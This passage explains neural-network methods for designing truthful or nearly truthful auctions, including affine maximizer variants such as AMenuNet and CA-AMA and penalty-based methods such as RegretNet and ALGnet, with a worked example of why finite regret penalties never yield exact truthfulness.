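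As with RochetNet, revenue can jump when the winning candidate changes, so training replaces the exact maximum with a softmax. In the two-item example, revenue rises with the bundle boost, reaching 1.3 at a boost of 0.4. Above 0.4, A gets both items for 0.9. With a single bidder, Lottery AMA essentially becomes RochetNet, because the price of each option is the highest boost on the list minus the option's own boost.

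Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson tested the method on two bidders and two items with values uniform between 0 and 1. It earned 0.868, compared with 0.833 for selling the items separately by Myerson's rule and 0.839 for selling them only as a pair. The trained auction used seven to ten of its 4,096 candidates, none of them lotteries. Lotteries mattered much more in a test designed to favour them, with two unit-demand bidders, four items and five possible combinations of values per bidder. Over eight training runs, Lottery AMA earned 2.06 on average, compared with 0.84 for an AMA without lotteries.

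The finished auctions use few candidates, but they benefit from starting with many. The researchers took the few candidates that a trained two-item auction used, reset them to their starting values, and retrained them without the others. Average revenue was 0.870, compared with 0.772 when they trained equally short lists from new random values. A long list apparently raises the chance that some candidates start in a good place. Lottery AMA had trouble with larger auctions. With five bidders and ten items, it did not beat selling the items separately, even after several attempts.

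### Generating the parameters with a transformer

*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces AMenuNet, a neural network that generates the AMA's parameters. Its input describes each bidder and item by either an identity number or public features, such as a bidder's industry. It never receives the bids, so the truthfulness proof still holds.

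The network first builds a representation of every bidder–item pair. It then applies a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, across all the items for each bidder and across all the bidders for each item. It uses the result to produce the candidates, a boost for each candidate, and a weight between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The candidates come from a softmax like the one in Lottery AMA. Reordering the bidders or items reorders the outcome in the same way, so the network does not have to learn that interchangeable bidders should be treated equally.

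The table shows the average revenue that Duan and colleagues measured for values uniform between 0 and 1.

| Auction | VCG | Myerson's rule for each item | Lottery AMA | AMenuNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 1.665 | 2.076 | 2.235 | 2.277 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 5.000 | 5.314 | 5.345 | 5.590 |
| 5 bidders, 5 items | 3.332 | 3.357 | 2.853 | 3.392 |

In the last row, Lottery AMA earned less than VCG, which is itself an AMA. Its 2,048 candidates could not cover the 3,125 ways of dividing five items among five bidders, but that cannot fully explain the shortfall, because AMenuNet beat VCG with only 1,024 candidates. Generating the parameters jointly seems to make training more effective.

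Where the optimal revenue is known, AMenuNet came close to it. It earned 99.6% of the optimum with three bidders whose values for a single item were exponentially distributed, and 98.4% with one bidder whose values for two items were uniform on [4, 7] and [4, 16].

Boosts were the most important of the three kinds of parameters. Without them, revenue fell from 1.311 to 1.214 for two bidders and three items with uniform values, and by more than half in a test with five bidders whose values for two items were negatively related. In the auction with two bidders and five items, the network learned on its own to set reserve prices, by giving a large boost to the candidate that sells nothing.

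The number of trainable weights in AMenuNet does not depend on the size of the auction, so a seller can train it on one size and use it on another. The auction stays truthful at the new size, but its revenue may be poor. In a test where public features determined the range of each bidder's values, a network trained on two bidders and five items earned 2.203 with ten items, which is more than Myerson's rule applied to each item (2.140) but less than a network trained directly on ten items (2.394). With two items, the same network earned only 0.121, compared with 0.427 for Myerson's rule.

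### What the class leaves out

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, under certain conditions, every truthful rule is an affine maximizer, so a designer would need only AMAs where those conditions hold. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) gives the conditions. There must be at least three possible outcomes, each participant's value for each outcome can be any real number, and the rule must use no lotteries and be able to produce every outcome.

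Additive bidders do not meet the condition on values. An additive bidder values two allocations equally if they give it the same items, never values an item below zero, and values a pair at exactly the sum of its parts. These restrictions leave fewer possible misreports, so more rules are truthful. Limiting the size of values can by itself make the theorem fail. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) gives an example with two participants, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1.

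A truthful auction outside the AMA class is easy to construct. Suppose a seller offers two items separately to two additive bidders. For item 1, the higher bid wins. For item 2, bidder 2's bid counts double. The winner of each item pays the lowest bid that would have won it. Neither bidder can gain by misreporting, but no AMA can reproduce this auction, because an AMA applies the same weight to all of a bidder's bids. Bidder 2's weight would have to equal bidder 1's for item 1 and be twice as large for item 2. An AMA also scores bids with linear functions, whereas MyersonNet can use nonlinear ones, as Myerson's solution requires for many distributions.

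Dobzinski and Nisan (2010), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, constructed other truthful auctions that are not affine maximizers. These auctions sell identical items to two bidders and come arbitrarily close to the highest possible total value for the bidders. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) covers the related problem of assigning two tasks to two machines with additive costs, and lists four classes of truthful mechanisms under a technical condition. One class consists of slightly relaxed affine rules. Mechanisms in another class assign each task independently, much like the separate auctions above.

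Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan proved in *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* that truthful auctions that meet an additional condition must be "almost affine maximizers". Duan and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the class of affine maximizers is broad. However, a revenue-maximising seller has no reason to impose the additional condition, and none of these theorems measures how much revenue the restriction to this class costs.

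Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GEMNET*, compared AMenuNet with GemNet, their own truthful method, which gives each bidder a separate menu. They used two bidders and two items with uniform values, fixed bidder 2's values at 0 and 0.6, and varied bidder 1's. In a large region where bidder 1 valued item 2 highly and item 1 very little, AMenuNet sold the bidder nothing and charged it nothing, while GemNet sold it item 2. In another test, with three bidders and three items, AMenuNet sometimes gave bidder 1 an item that it valued at zero and both rivals valued at 0.2.

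Wang and colleagues attribute such choices to the limits of affine maximizers, but imperfect training probably contributed. In the two-item auction, AMenuNet earned 0.863, while an affine maximizer that Pingzhong Tang and Tuomas Sandholm tuned using theory in 2012 earned 0.871, which closes about half of the gap to GemNet's 0.878.

### Adding a charge for correlated values

The restriction loses more revenue when bidders' values are correlated, because an AMA without lotteries, like MyersonNet, can never lower the winner's price when a rival bids higher. Suppose two bidders compete for one item, bidder 1's value $v_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and bidder 2's value is always $1 - v_1$. A seller who infers each bidder's value from the other's bid can charge the higher bidder its full value and earn 0.75 on average. An AMA such as a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 earns only 0.5.

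*Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by adding a charge to each bidder's AMA payment. A second neural network calculates the charge from the other bidders' bids alone. If the values above are 0.8 and 0.2, bidder 1 pays 0.2 in an ordinary second-price auction. Given bidder 2's bid, bidder 1's surplus must be 0.6, so the added charge is 0.6 and the total payment is 0.8.

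The extended auction, called CA-AMA, keeps two constraints exact and relaxes the third during training:

- **Truthfulness is exact.** A bidder cannot influence its extra charge, so the charge does not affect which bid is best.
- **Feasibility is exact.** The auction still chooses from a list of feasible allocations.
- **Individual rationality is penalised.** If bidder 1's value were 0.7 instead of the predicted 0.8, it would lose 0.1 by taking part. Training adds such losses to the loss function, with a penalty that grows when they exceed a target.

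This penalty takes much less computation than one for untruthfulness, because the program can read a bidder's loss directly from the outcome instead of searching for the bidder's best misreport. During training, the program first learns the AMA and the charges together, using the softmax, then freezes the AMA and refines the charges using exact payments.

A final step can make individual rationality exact too. After seeing the outcome, any bidder that would lose money may opt out, receiving and paying nothing. A bidder's utility therefore changes from $u$ to $\max(u, 0)$. A bid that maximises $u$ also maximises $\max(u, 0)$, so truthful bidding is still optimal.

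Sun and colleagues tested 12 auctions with negatively correlated values, from two bidders and two items to three bidders and ten items. With the opt-out, CA-AMA earned between 1% and 27% more than AMenuNet, and the gains were generally largest where the correlation was strongest. Part of this advantage comes from using the correlation, which AMenuNet cannot do. But CA-AMA also earned 3% to 18% more than a network that uses the correlation but sells each item separately. The opt-out reduced revenue by between 0.5% and about 4%, so most of the gain does not depend on overcharging bidders.

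The guarantee covers only bidders who act alone. Sun and colleagues warn that bidders who understand how rival bids affect their charges might collude to lower them. The extra charge also does not help in every auction. They proved that with one item, independent values and no lotteries, the best CA-AMA earns exactly as much as the best AMA. They conjecture that the same holds for several items, in which case the extra charge would not raise revenue on the standard test problems with independent uniform values.

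## How does a penalty teach a network to be nearly truthful?

CA-AMA keeps truthfulness exact and penalises bidders' losses, whereas RegretNet builds in feasibility and individual rationality and penalises untruthfulness. During training, a search looks for misreports that would benefit a bidder, and the loss function adds a penalty for any gain the search finds. The finished auction is only nearly truthful, but the designer does not have to restrict it to a class such as the affine maximizers. The method dates from 2017, and Dütting and colleagues published a journal version in 2024.

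### The two networks

RegretNet consists of two ordinary feed-forward networks that both take all $nm$ bids as input. One computes the allocation and the other computes the payments.

For each item, the allocation network produces a score for every bidder and one for a dummy bidder, which stands for leaving the item unsold. A softmax turns the $n+1$ scores $s_{ij}$ for item $j$ into probabilities:

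$$g_{ij}(b) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n+1} e^{s_{kj}}}.$$

The probabilities for an item, including the dummy bidder's, add up to 1, so the real bidders can never receive more than the whole item.

The payment network produces one number per bidder, which a sigmoid function squeezes into a fraction $\tilde p_i$ between 0 and 1. The bidder pays this fraction of what its allocation is worth according to its own bids:

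$$p_i(b) = \tilde p_i(b)\sum_j g_{ij}(b)\, b_{ij}.$$

Suppose the scores for item 1 are 2 for bidder A, 1 for bidder B and 0 for the dummy, and the scores for item 2 are 0, 1 and 0. A then gets item 1 with probability 0.665 and item 2 with probability 0.212. If A bids 0.8 and 0.3, this allocation is worth 0.596 to it according to its bids, and with a payment fraction of 0.7 it pays 0.417. If the bids are truthful, A's utility is 0.179. No setting of the weights can make this negative, because the fraction cannot exceed 1. The payment is an average over the lottery. The seller can collect it by charging A 70% of its bid for each item it receives, so a truthful bidder never pays more than its items are worth to it.

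So far, nothing stops A from bidding too low. If it bid 0.7 for item 1 and the networks' outputs stayed the same, it would pay 0.370 and gain 0.047. In a truthful auction, the outputs must change with the bids to cancel such gains. For example, to sell one item at a fixed price of 1/2, the allocation probability must jump from 0 to 1 at a bid of 1/2, and the payment fraction for a higher bid $b$ must be $1/(2b)$, which falls from 1 to 0.5 as $b$ rises from 1/2 to 1. RegretNet has no such rule built in, so it has to learn one during training.

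The same design works for other kinds of bidders if the allocation network changes. For unit-demand bidders, the network computes two probabilities for each bidder and item, one from a softmax over bidders and one from a softmax over items, and uses the smaller. The resulting probabilities then sum to at most 1 for each item and for each bidder. A similar construction handles bidders with arbitrary values for bundles, but it needs outputs for all $2^m$ bundles of $m$ items, so it is practical only when there are few items.

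### The loss function

Dütting and colleagues train both networks with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation with constraints. Let $\widehat{\mathrm{rev}}(w)$ be the average revenue over the $L$ sampled value profiles, $\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w)$ bidder $i$'s average regret, and $\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_{\mathrm{total}}(w)$ the sum of this regret over all bidders. The loss is

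$$-\,\widehat{\mathrm{rev}}(w) \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\,\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_{\mathrm{total}}(w)^2.$$

The first term is revenue with a minus sign, since training minimises the loss. In the second term, the multiplier $\lambda_i$ sets how much regret adds to the loss. If $\lambda_i$ is 5 and regret is close to zero, a change in the network's weights that adds 0.01 to revenue lowers the loss only if it adds less than 0.002 to regret. The third term penalises further regret more heavily when total regret is already large.

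The program raises the multipliers during training:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \rho\,\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w).$$

Regret is never negative, so the price of regret can only go up. Training therefore concentrates on revenue at first and on regret later.

### The training loop

The loss contains a maximum over all possible misreports, which has no formula. RegretNet estimates it with an inner search:

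1. The program takes a batch of 128 value profiles from the training sample.
2. For each bidder in each profile, it starts from a trial misreport $v_i'$ and improves it with 25 steps of gradient ascent on the bidder's utility, $v_i' \leftarrow v_i' + 0.1\,\nabla_{v_i'}\, u_i^w\big(v_i; (v_i', v_{-i})\big)$. The other bidders stay truthful.
3. It holds these misreports fixed and adjusts the networks' weights to lower the loss. This raises payments while making the misreports less attractive compared with the truth.
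4. After every 100 batches, it updates the multipliers. It also increases $\rho$, which starts at 1, after every second pass through the sample.

The program stores the misreports for each batch and starts from them the next time it processes that batch. The training sample has 640,000 profiles, or 5,000 batches, and training makes up to 80 passes through it. This requires up to 400,000 updates of the weights and 10 million steps of the inner search, each of which adjusts a misreport for every bidder in 128 profiles. Most attempts to reduce RegretNet's computation have therefore focused on this search.

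### The original results

After training, Dütting and colleagues measured revenue and regret on 10,000 new profiles. To measure regret, they searched more thoroughly than in training, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points. The table compares RegretNet's revenue with the known optimum for one bidder, and with the better of two earlier truthful auctions for two bidders. Reported regret was below 0.001 per bidder in every row.

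| Bidders and values for two items | Comparison | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 additive, uniform on [0, 1] | 0.550 (optimum) | 0.554 |
| 1 additive, uniform on [4, 16] and [4, 7] | 9.781 (optimum) | 9.734 |
| 1 additive, uniform on a triangle | 0.388 (optimum) | 0.392 |
| 1 unit-demand, uniform on [0, 1] | 0.384 (optimum) | 0.384 |
| 1 unit-demand, uniform on [2, 3] | 2.137 (optimum) | 2.137 |
| 2 additive, uniform on [0, 1] | 0.862 | 0.878 |
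| 2 with a random bonus or penalty for the pair | 2.765 | 2.871 |
| 2 with a bonus or penalty and unequal ranges | 4.209 | 4.270 |

The learned allocation rules also closely resembled the optimal rules where those were known. At the time, this was strong evidence that one general method could rediscover results that had taken economists decades to find.

Two of the one-bidder figures are above the optimum. Only sampling error or a violation of truthfulness can explain this, and Dütting and colleagues attribute it to the small remaining regret. For two additive bidders, earlier auctions from two truthful families earned 0.860 and 0.862. Dütting and colleagues argue that regret is unlikely to explain RegretNet's lead of 0.016, because regret added only 0.004 in the one-bidder case. The comparison gives their argument some support, but the same amount of regret can raise revenue more in one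 auction than in another.

RegretNet also handled auctions far too large for linear programming, in less than 13 hours. With three bidders, ten items and uniform values, it earned 5.541, about 4% more than selling each item by Myerson's rule. With five bidders and ten items, it earned 6.778, only about 1% more than selling the items separately in this way. The reported limits on regret were looser for these larger auctions, at 0.002 and 0.005 per bidder. All the reported regret figures may understate the true regret, because gradient ascent can miss the best misreport.

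### The generalisation bound

Dütting and colleagues state their bound on the gap between the training sample and new values as follows. Scale values so that no bundle is worth more than 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every auction in the class satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathrm{rgt}_i(w) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w) + 2\Delta_L + C'\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{L}},$$

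where $\mathrm{rgt}_i(w)$ is expected regret and $C'$ is a constant. A similar inequality holds for revenue. The term $\Delta_L$ reflects how many different auctions the networks can represent. With additive bidders, it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{R\,d\,\log\big(LW\max\{K, mn\}\big)}{L}}$$

for networks with $R$ hidden layers of $K$ units and $d$ weights, whose absolute values add up to at most $W$. This shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

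The theorem guarantees little at the sample sizes used in practice. For two bidders and two items, networks with two hidden layers of 100 units have about 22,000 weights. With 640,000 profiles, the expression above, without its unspecified constant, is about 1.1 even if $W$ is only 1. Regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so unless the constant is small, the bound rules out no possible level of regret. The tests on new profiles are better evidence that regret stays low.

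Even with an unlimited sample, the bound would not show that a trained auction is nearly truthful. The sample regret in the formula is the most a bidder could gain from any misreport, whereas training measures only the gain from misreports that gradient ascent finds. The bound also concerns average regret, so a bidder could still gain a lot by misreporting at a few profiles, and it applies only if new values come from the same distribution as the sample. It does not guarantee that training will reach low regret or high revenue, since the loss is not convex and gradient descent can stop at a poor solution.

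### Setting the price of regret

The results depend heavily on how quickly the penalty on regret rises during training. In *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020) count five settings that control this schedule, and note that the original experiments used different values for different auctions. When they trained RegretNet for five bidders and ten items with the schedule meant for one bidder and two items, revenue fell from 6.749 to 4.768, far below the revenue from selling each item separately with Myerson's rule. When they used the larger auction's schedule for the smaller one, revenue fell from 0.552 to 0.332 and regret rose from 0.0001 to 0.018.

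Rahme and colleagues replaced the schedule with a fixed loss in a system called ALGnet. If $P$ is total expected revenue and $R$ is total expected regret, ALGnet minimises

$$-\big(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R}\big) + R.$$

The square roots come from a theorem about one-bidder auctions, which says that a seller can convert an auction with revenue $P$ and regret $R$ into a truthful one that earns $(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{R})^2$. This lets us compare auctions that are not fully truthful. One with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 earns 0.746 after conversion, while one with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 earns 0.81, so the second is better. The last term, $+R$, has no such justification, but it sped up training. Rahme and colleagues had no proof for several bidders, but used the same loss there because it worked well.

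The formula replaces a schedule because the weight on regret rises automatically as regret falls. At a revenue of 0.55, one unit of regret counts as much as about 9 units of revenue when regret is 0.01, and about 76 units when regret is 0.0001.

ALGnet's revenue was close to RegretNet's. Over five runs, it averaged 0.879 against RegretNet's 0.878 with two bidders and two items, and 5.562 against 5.541 with three bidders and ten items. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In practice, ALGnet frees the designer from searching for a schedule. Its fixed loss also suits changing markets. When Rahme and colleagues steadily widened the range of values during training, ALGnet kept adapting, while the original version of RegretNet, trained on a fixed sample, did not.

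Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, let the designer choose the amount of regret directly. The designer sets a budget $R_{\max}$ for total regret as a share of revenue. With a budget of 0.001 and revenue of 6, for example, total regret may be 0.006, or 0.002 for each of three bidders. Training minimises $-P + \gamma R$, and after every update of the weights the program adjusts the single multiplier:

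$$\gamma \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\; \gamma + 0.5\,\ln\frac{R/P}{R_{\max}}\Big\}.$$

$\gamma$ rises by 0.35 when regret is twice the budget and falls by 0.35 when regret is half the budget. RegretNet's multipliers can never fall, because its target is zero regret. The budget starts at 0.01 and shrinks to its final value over the first two thirds of training, because a tight budget from the start could trap training at an auction with no regret but little revenue.

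The same settings worked in all of Ivanov and colleagues' experiments, and training usually ended with regret close to the budget. Cutting the budget from 0.001 to 0.0001 also lowered revenue. With two bidders and two items, RegretNet's revenue fell from 0.889 to 0.825, less than the 0.839 a seller can earn truthfully by selling the items only as a pair.

### Networks for auctions of different sizes

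RegretNet works only for a fixed number of bidders and items, and it lacks AMenuNet's built-in symmetry between interchangeable bidders and items. Ivanov and colleagues designed RegretFormer, a network that has this symmetry. It first combines each bid with averages of the other bids for the same item, by the same bidder and in the whole auction. It then applies attention, the core operation of transformers, which updates the representation of each bid using a weighted average of the others. One attention layer operates across the items for each bidder, and another across the bidders for each item. The outputs are again softmax probabilities and payment fractions, so the auction still satisfies feasibility and individual rationality exactly.

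With a regret budget of 0.001, three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer earned 6.121 and RegretNet 5.590. EquivariantNet, an earlier network with the same symmetry but no attention, earned 5.744, so symmetry alone does not explain the improvement. RegretFormer had no advantage with one bidder and two items, and it takes longer to train.

RegretFormer accepts auctions of any size, but its truthfulness does not reliably carry over to sizes it was not trained on. After training on two bidders and five items, it had a regret of about 0.001 with three items, but 0.28 per bidder with three bidders and ten items. Training on a mixture of five sizes, with two or three bidders, helped. Regret was then 0.009 on an unseen size with three bidders and seven items. AMenuNet can lose revenue at a new size but always stays truthful.

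Real bidders often differ in ways that the seller can observe. Duan, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design*, introduced CITransNet, which takes the bids and public features of the bidders and items as input. Like AMenuNet, it uses transformers across items and across bidders. But a general network computes its allocation and payments from the bids, so it needs a regret penalty, which Duan and colleagues apply using the augmented Lagrangian.

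In a test with one item and five bidders, the features determined the range of each bidder's values. CITransNet earned 0.366, close to the optimum of 0.367, while RegretNet without the features earned 0.329. With five bidders and ten items, CITransNet earned 3.899, compared with 3.684 for Myerson's rule applied to each item. A version of RegretNet that received the features earned 2.999, so the architecture matters as well as the extra information. Reported regret was below 0.001 in all these tests.

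CITransNet also generalised better than RegretFormer to new numbers of bidders. After training with three bidders and ten items, its reported regret stayed below 0.001 with up to seven bidders, although it beat Myerson's rule only with up to five. This result is not directly comparable with RegretFormer's, because each value in CITransNet's test was close to a number determined by the public features, so a seller could set good prices while relying much less on the bids.

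### Making the search for misreports cheaper

RegretNet searches for each misreport separately, even when two value profiles are almost identical. ALGnet instead trains a second neural network, the misreporter, which takes a value profile and outputs a misreport for every bidder. The misreporter is trained to raise the bidders' utility from misreporting in the current auction, while the designer network is trained to raise revenue and lower the regret measured from these misreports. Rahme and colleagues describe this as a two-player game, which is not zero-sum because the designer network is also rewarded for revenue.

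The misreporter received 100 updates for every update of the designer network, so the method saves computation only as far as what the misreporter learns from one profile applies to others. Its misreports can also become outdated when the auction changes. Early in training, Rahme and colleagues often restarted the misreporter with new random weights, which they found sped up training.

*Accelerating Automated Auction Design using Sufficiency of Local Incentive Compatibility* (Okada, 2025) cuts the search to a single step. It relies on a 2012 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, which shows that if bidders are additive and their possible values form a convex set, an auction where no bidder can gain from a small misreport is truthful for all misreports. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The theorem also requires that a bidder whose true values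 match the small misreport can't gain by reporting the original values.

To see why this is enough, fix the rival bids and draw a straight line from a bidder's true values $v$ to any misreport $b$. Let $v^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)v + \alpha b$ be a point on the line, with allocation $g_\alpha$ and payment $p_\alpha$, and take a second point $v^{\beta}$ slightly closer to $b$. Local truthfulness means that neither type gains by imitating the other:

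$$v^{\alpha}\cdot(g_\alpha - g_\beta) \ge p_\alpha - p_\beta, \qquad v^{\beta}\cdot(g_\beta - g_\alpha) \ge p_\beta - p_\alpha.$$

Multiply the first inequality by $\beta$ and the second by $\alpha$, and add them. Since $\beta v^{\alpha} - \alpha v^{\beta} = (\beta-\alpha)v$, dividing by $\beta - \alpha$ gives

$$v\cdot g_\alpha - p_\alpha \;\ge\; v\cdot g_\beta - p_\beta.$$

A bidder with true values $v$ therefore never gains by moving its report a little further from the truth along the line. A series of such steps leads to $b$, so reporting $b$ cannot be better than reporting truthfully.

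Okada therefore starts the search at the true values and takes one step of gradient ascent instead of 25. Okada trained both versions with a regret budget, then measured regret with a full search. The table shows the results for additive bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Auction | Search steps | Revenue | Regret | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 25 | 0.887 | 0.0004 | 2.94 |
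| 2 bidders, 2 items | 1 | 0.882 | 0.0007 | 0.58 |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 25 | 2.310 | 0.0015 | 3.41 |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 1 | 2.257 | 0.0016 | 0.68 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 25 | 5.635 | 0.0022 | 6.51 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 1 | 5.675 | 0.0061 | 1.27 |

Training took about 80% less time, but regret was higher in all three auctions and two further tests. Regret almost tripled in the largest auction, so the slightly higher revenue there is not evidence that the shorter search produced a better auction.

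Carroll's theorem does not rule out such increases, because it applies only when local truthfulness is exact. If each short step towards $b$ can bring a tiny gain, the gains can add up to a large one. A single gradient step from the truthful report can also miss a local violation, because the slope of utility is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Okada leaves the search for a guarantee to future work.

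## Why does a penalty not give an exactly truthful auction?

Penalty methods leave some regret for four reasons. The penalty weakens as the auction gets close to truthful. The penalty applies to average regret, which can be tiny even when some bidders gain a lot by misreporting. The search for misreports may miss the best one. And a smooth network can only approximate the jumps in an optimal auction. The weakening penalty is the most basic problem, because it would remain even with a perfectly flexible network, unlimited data and an exact search.

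### Why every finite penalty leaves some regret

Suppose a program must make a number $x$ as large as possible while keeping it equal to 1. If it adds a penalty of $\lambda(x-1)^2$ for violations, the loss is $-x + \lambda(x-1)^2$, which is lowest at $x = 1 + 1/(2\lambda)$. This is 1.05 when $\lambda$ is 10 and 1.0005 when $\lambda$ is 1,000, but no finite $\lambda$ gives exactly 1. The slope of the penalty at $x = 1$ is zero, so raising $x$ slightly above 1 adds less to the loss through the penalty than it removes through the $-x$ term.

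Regret can behave in the same way. It is never negative, so zero is its lowest value, and a smooth function has zero slope at its lowest point. With one bidder, the gradient of RegretNet's loss at a truthful auction where regret is smooth is therefore

$$-\nabla\mathrm{rev} + (\lambda + \rho\,\mathrm{rgt})\,\nabla\mathrm{rgt} \;=\; -\nabla\mathrm{rev}.$$

Both penalty terms have dropped out, so the next training step raises revenue as if there were no truthfulness constraint. A penalty is exact if some finite weight makes the constrained solution a minimum of the loss. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, proves in general that a smooth penalty can be exact only if the constrained solution also satisfies the conditions for an optimum without the constraint. The best truthful auction does not satisfy them, because the seller can raise the calculated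 revenue by charging truthful bidders slightly more.

### A worked example

Consider one item and one bidder, whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. The best truthful auction is a fixed price of 1/2, which earns 1/4. The seller now replaces the sharp price with a window of width $w$ (here a width, not the network's weights), running from $a = b - w$ to $b$:

- A report below $a$ wins nothing and costs nothing.
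- A report $r$ inside the window wins with probability $(r-a)/w$, which rises from 0 to 1, and the bidder pays $r$ if it wins.
- A report above $b$ always wins, and the bidder pays $b$.

If the bidder is truthful, the expected revenue is

$$\int_a^b v\,\frac{v-a}{w}\,dv + b(1-b) \;=\; \frac{wb}{2} - \frac{w^2}{6} + b(1-b).$$

This is highest at $b = 1/2 + w/4$, where it equals $1/4 + w/4 - 5w^2/48$.

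A truthful bidder in the window has zero utility, because it pays its full value whenever it wins. Its best misreport is halfway between $a$ and its value $v$, for a gain of $(v-a)^2/(4w)$. Bidders with values up to $w$ above the window can also gain by reporting a value inside it, because the lower price more than makes up for the risk of losing. Their gain is $(b+w-v)^2/(4w)$. Each group adds $w^2/12$ to expected regret, for a total of $w^2/6$. (These formulas hold for $w$ up to 0.4, so that $b+w$ is at most 1.)

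With $w = 0.06$, the window runs from 0.455 to 0.515. Expected regret is only 0.0006, yet revenue is 0.2646, which is 5.9% more than any truthful auction can earn. The bidder with the most to gain from misreporting has a value of 0.515. It can report 0.485 and win half the time at a price 0.03 below its value, so its regret is 0.015.

Almost all the extra revenue comes from bidders with values above the window. A truthful auction with the same winning probabilities would charge them the midpoint of the window, 0.485, but this one charges 0.515. Most of them can't gain by reporting a value in the window, because they would lose the item too often. The seller therefore collects 0.03 more from nearly half of all bidders, while only those close to the window have any regret.

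The extra revenue also depends on bidders telling the truth. If each bidder chose its best misreport, the seller would earn 0.2486, slightly less than with the fixed price.

Extra revenue is roughly proportional to the width, and regret to the square of the width, so extra revenue grows with the square root of regret (about $0.61\sqrt{\mathrm{rgt}}$ in this example). Reducing regret by a factor of 100 therefore reduces extra revenue by only a factor of 10.

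Now suppose training minimises $\lambda$ times expected regret minus revenue. For $\lambda$ of at least 1.25, the best width is

$$w = \frac{6}{5 + 8\lambda},$$

which is positive for every finite $\lambda$. The table shows the result for four penalties.

| $\lambda$ | Best width | Expected regret | Largest regret | Revenue above the truthful optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.0030 | 0.033 | 12.6% |
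| 10 | 0.071 | 0.00083 | 0.018 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0000093 | 0.0019 | 0.74% |
| 1,000 | 0.00075 | 0.000000094 | 0.00019 | 0.075% |

Every truthful auction has a loss of at least −1/4, and the best window always has a loss below −1/4, so no truthful auction can minimise the loss. This holds even if other untruthful auctions have a lower loss than the best window.

Adding RegretNet's quadratic penalty does not change this. Since expected regret is $w^2/6$, the term $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\mathrm{rgt}^2$ equals $\rho w^4/72$, which is even flatter near zero. The slope of the whole loss at $w = 0$ is still −1/4, whatever $\lambda$ and $\rho$ are. Because the quadratic term is weak when regret is small, using it on its own with $\rho = 1{,}000$ would leave a window of width 0.158, about the same as a plain penalty with $\lambda = 4.1$.

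### What raising the penalty can and cannot do

A designer who accepts some regret can choose how much by adjusting the penalty. In the example, $\lambda \approx 12$ holds expected regret at 0.0006, and $\lambda \approx 124$ holds it at a hundredth of that. The method of Ivanov and colleagues adjusts the penalty automatically to meet a regret budget, but with a budget of zero the penalty would have to rise without limit.

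RegretNet is designed to reach zero regret, but its multipliers rise more and more slowly because each increase is proportional to the remaining regret. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 5 in the window example, $\rho$ rises in steps from 1 to 40, and training finds the best width before each update. After 4,000 updates, the number in a full RegretNet training run, $\lambda$ would be only about 28 and expected regret would still be about 0.0001.

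The augmented Lagrangian method works better for ordinary constraints. If we write the constraint in the first example as $x - 1 = 0$, a multiplier of 1 exactly cancels the reward for raising $x$, and a quadratic term then keeps $x$ at 1. Dütting and colleagues cite a theorem that, under some conditions, any $\rho$ above a threshold brings training close to a solution. Such results usually require the constraints to have linearly independent gradients at the solution. Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, describes this condition as guaranteeing unique multipliers. A constraint whose gradient is zero at the solution cannot meet it.

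Starting with a huge penalty makes the loss ill-conditioned, as Abbasov notes, meaning that it is far more sensitive to some changes than to others. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$ in the window example, the loss curves about 170 times more sharply when the width changes than when the price does. Gradient steps small enough to keep the width stable would adjust the price very slowly.

Experiments with three bidders and ten items show how much a strong penalty can reduce revenue. When Rahme and colleagues trained RegretNet with $\rho$ rising in steps of 50 instead of 1, regret fell from 0.0017 to 0.0007, but revenue fell from 5.527 to 4.825. Ivanov and colleagues cut RegretNet's regret budget to a tenth, which reduced regret from 0.0020 to 0.0006 and revenue from 5.590 to 5.020. In both experiments, RegretNet with the stricter penalty earned less than the 5.31 from selling each item separately by Myerson's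 rule, which is exactly truthful. Some of the lost revenue probably depended on violations of truthfulness, but earning less than a simple truthful auction is a failure of training.

### When a finite penalty can be exact

If the penalty in the first example is $\lambda|x-1|$ instead of the squared difference, any $\lambda$ above 1 keeps $x$ at exactly 1. The absolute value has a kink at 1, so the penalty for even the smallest violation is $\lambda$ times its size. Dolgopolik shows that a penalty is exact at a solution if and only if the ratio of the objective's gain to the violation stays bounded near that solution. The window does not meet this condition, because the extra revenue divided by regret is about $1.5/w$, which grows without limit as $w$ shrinks.

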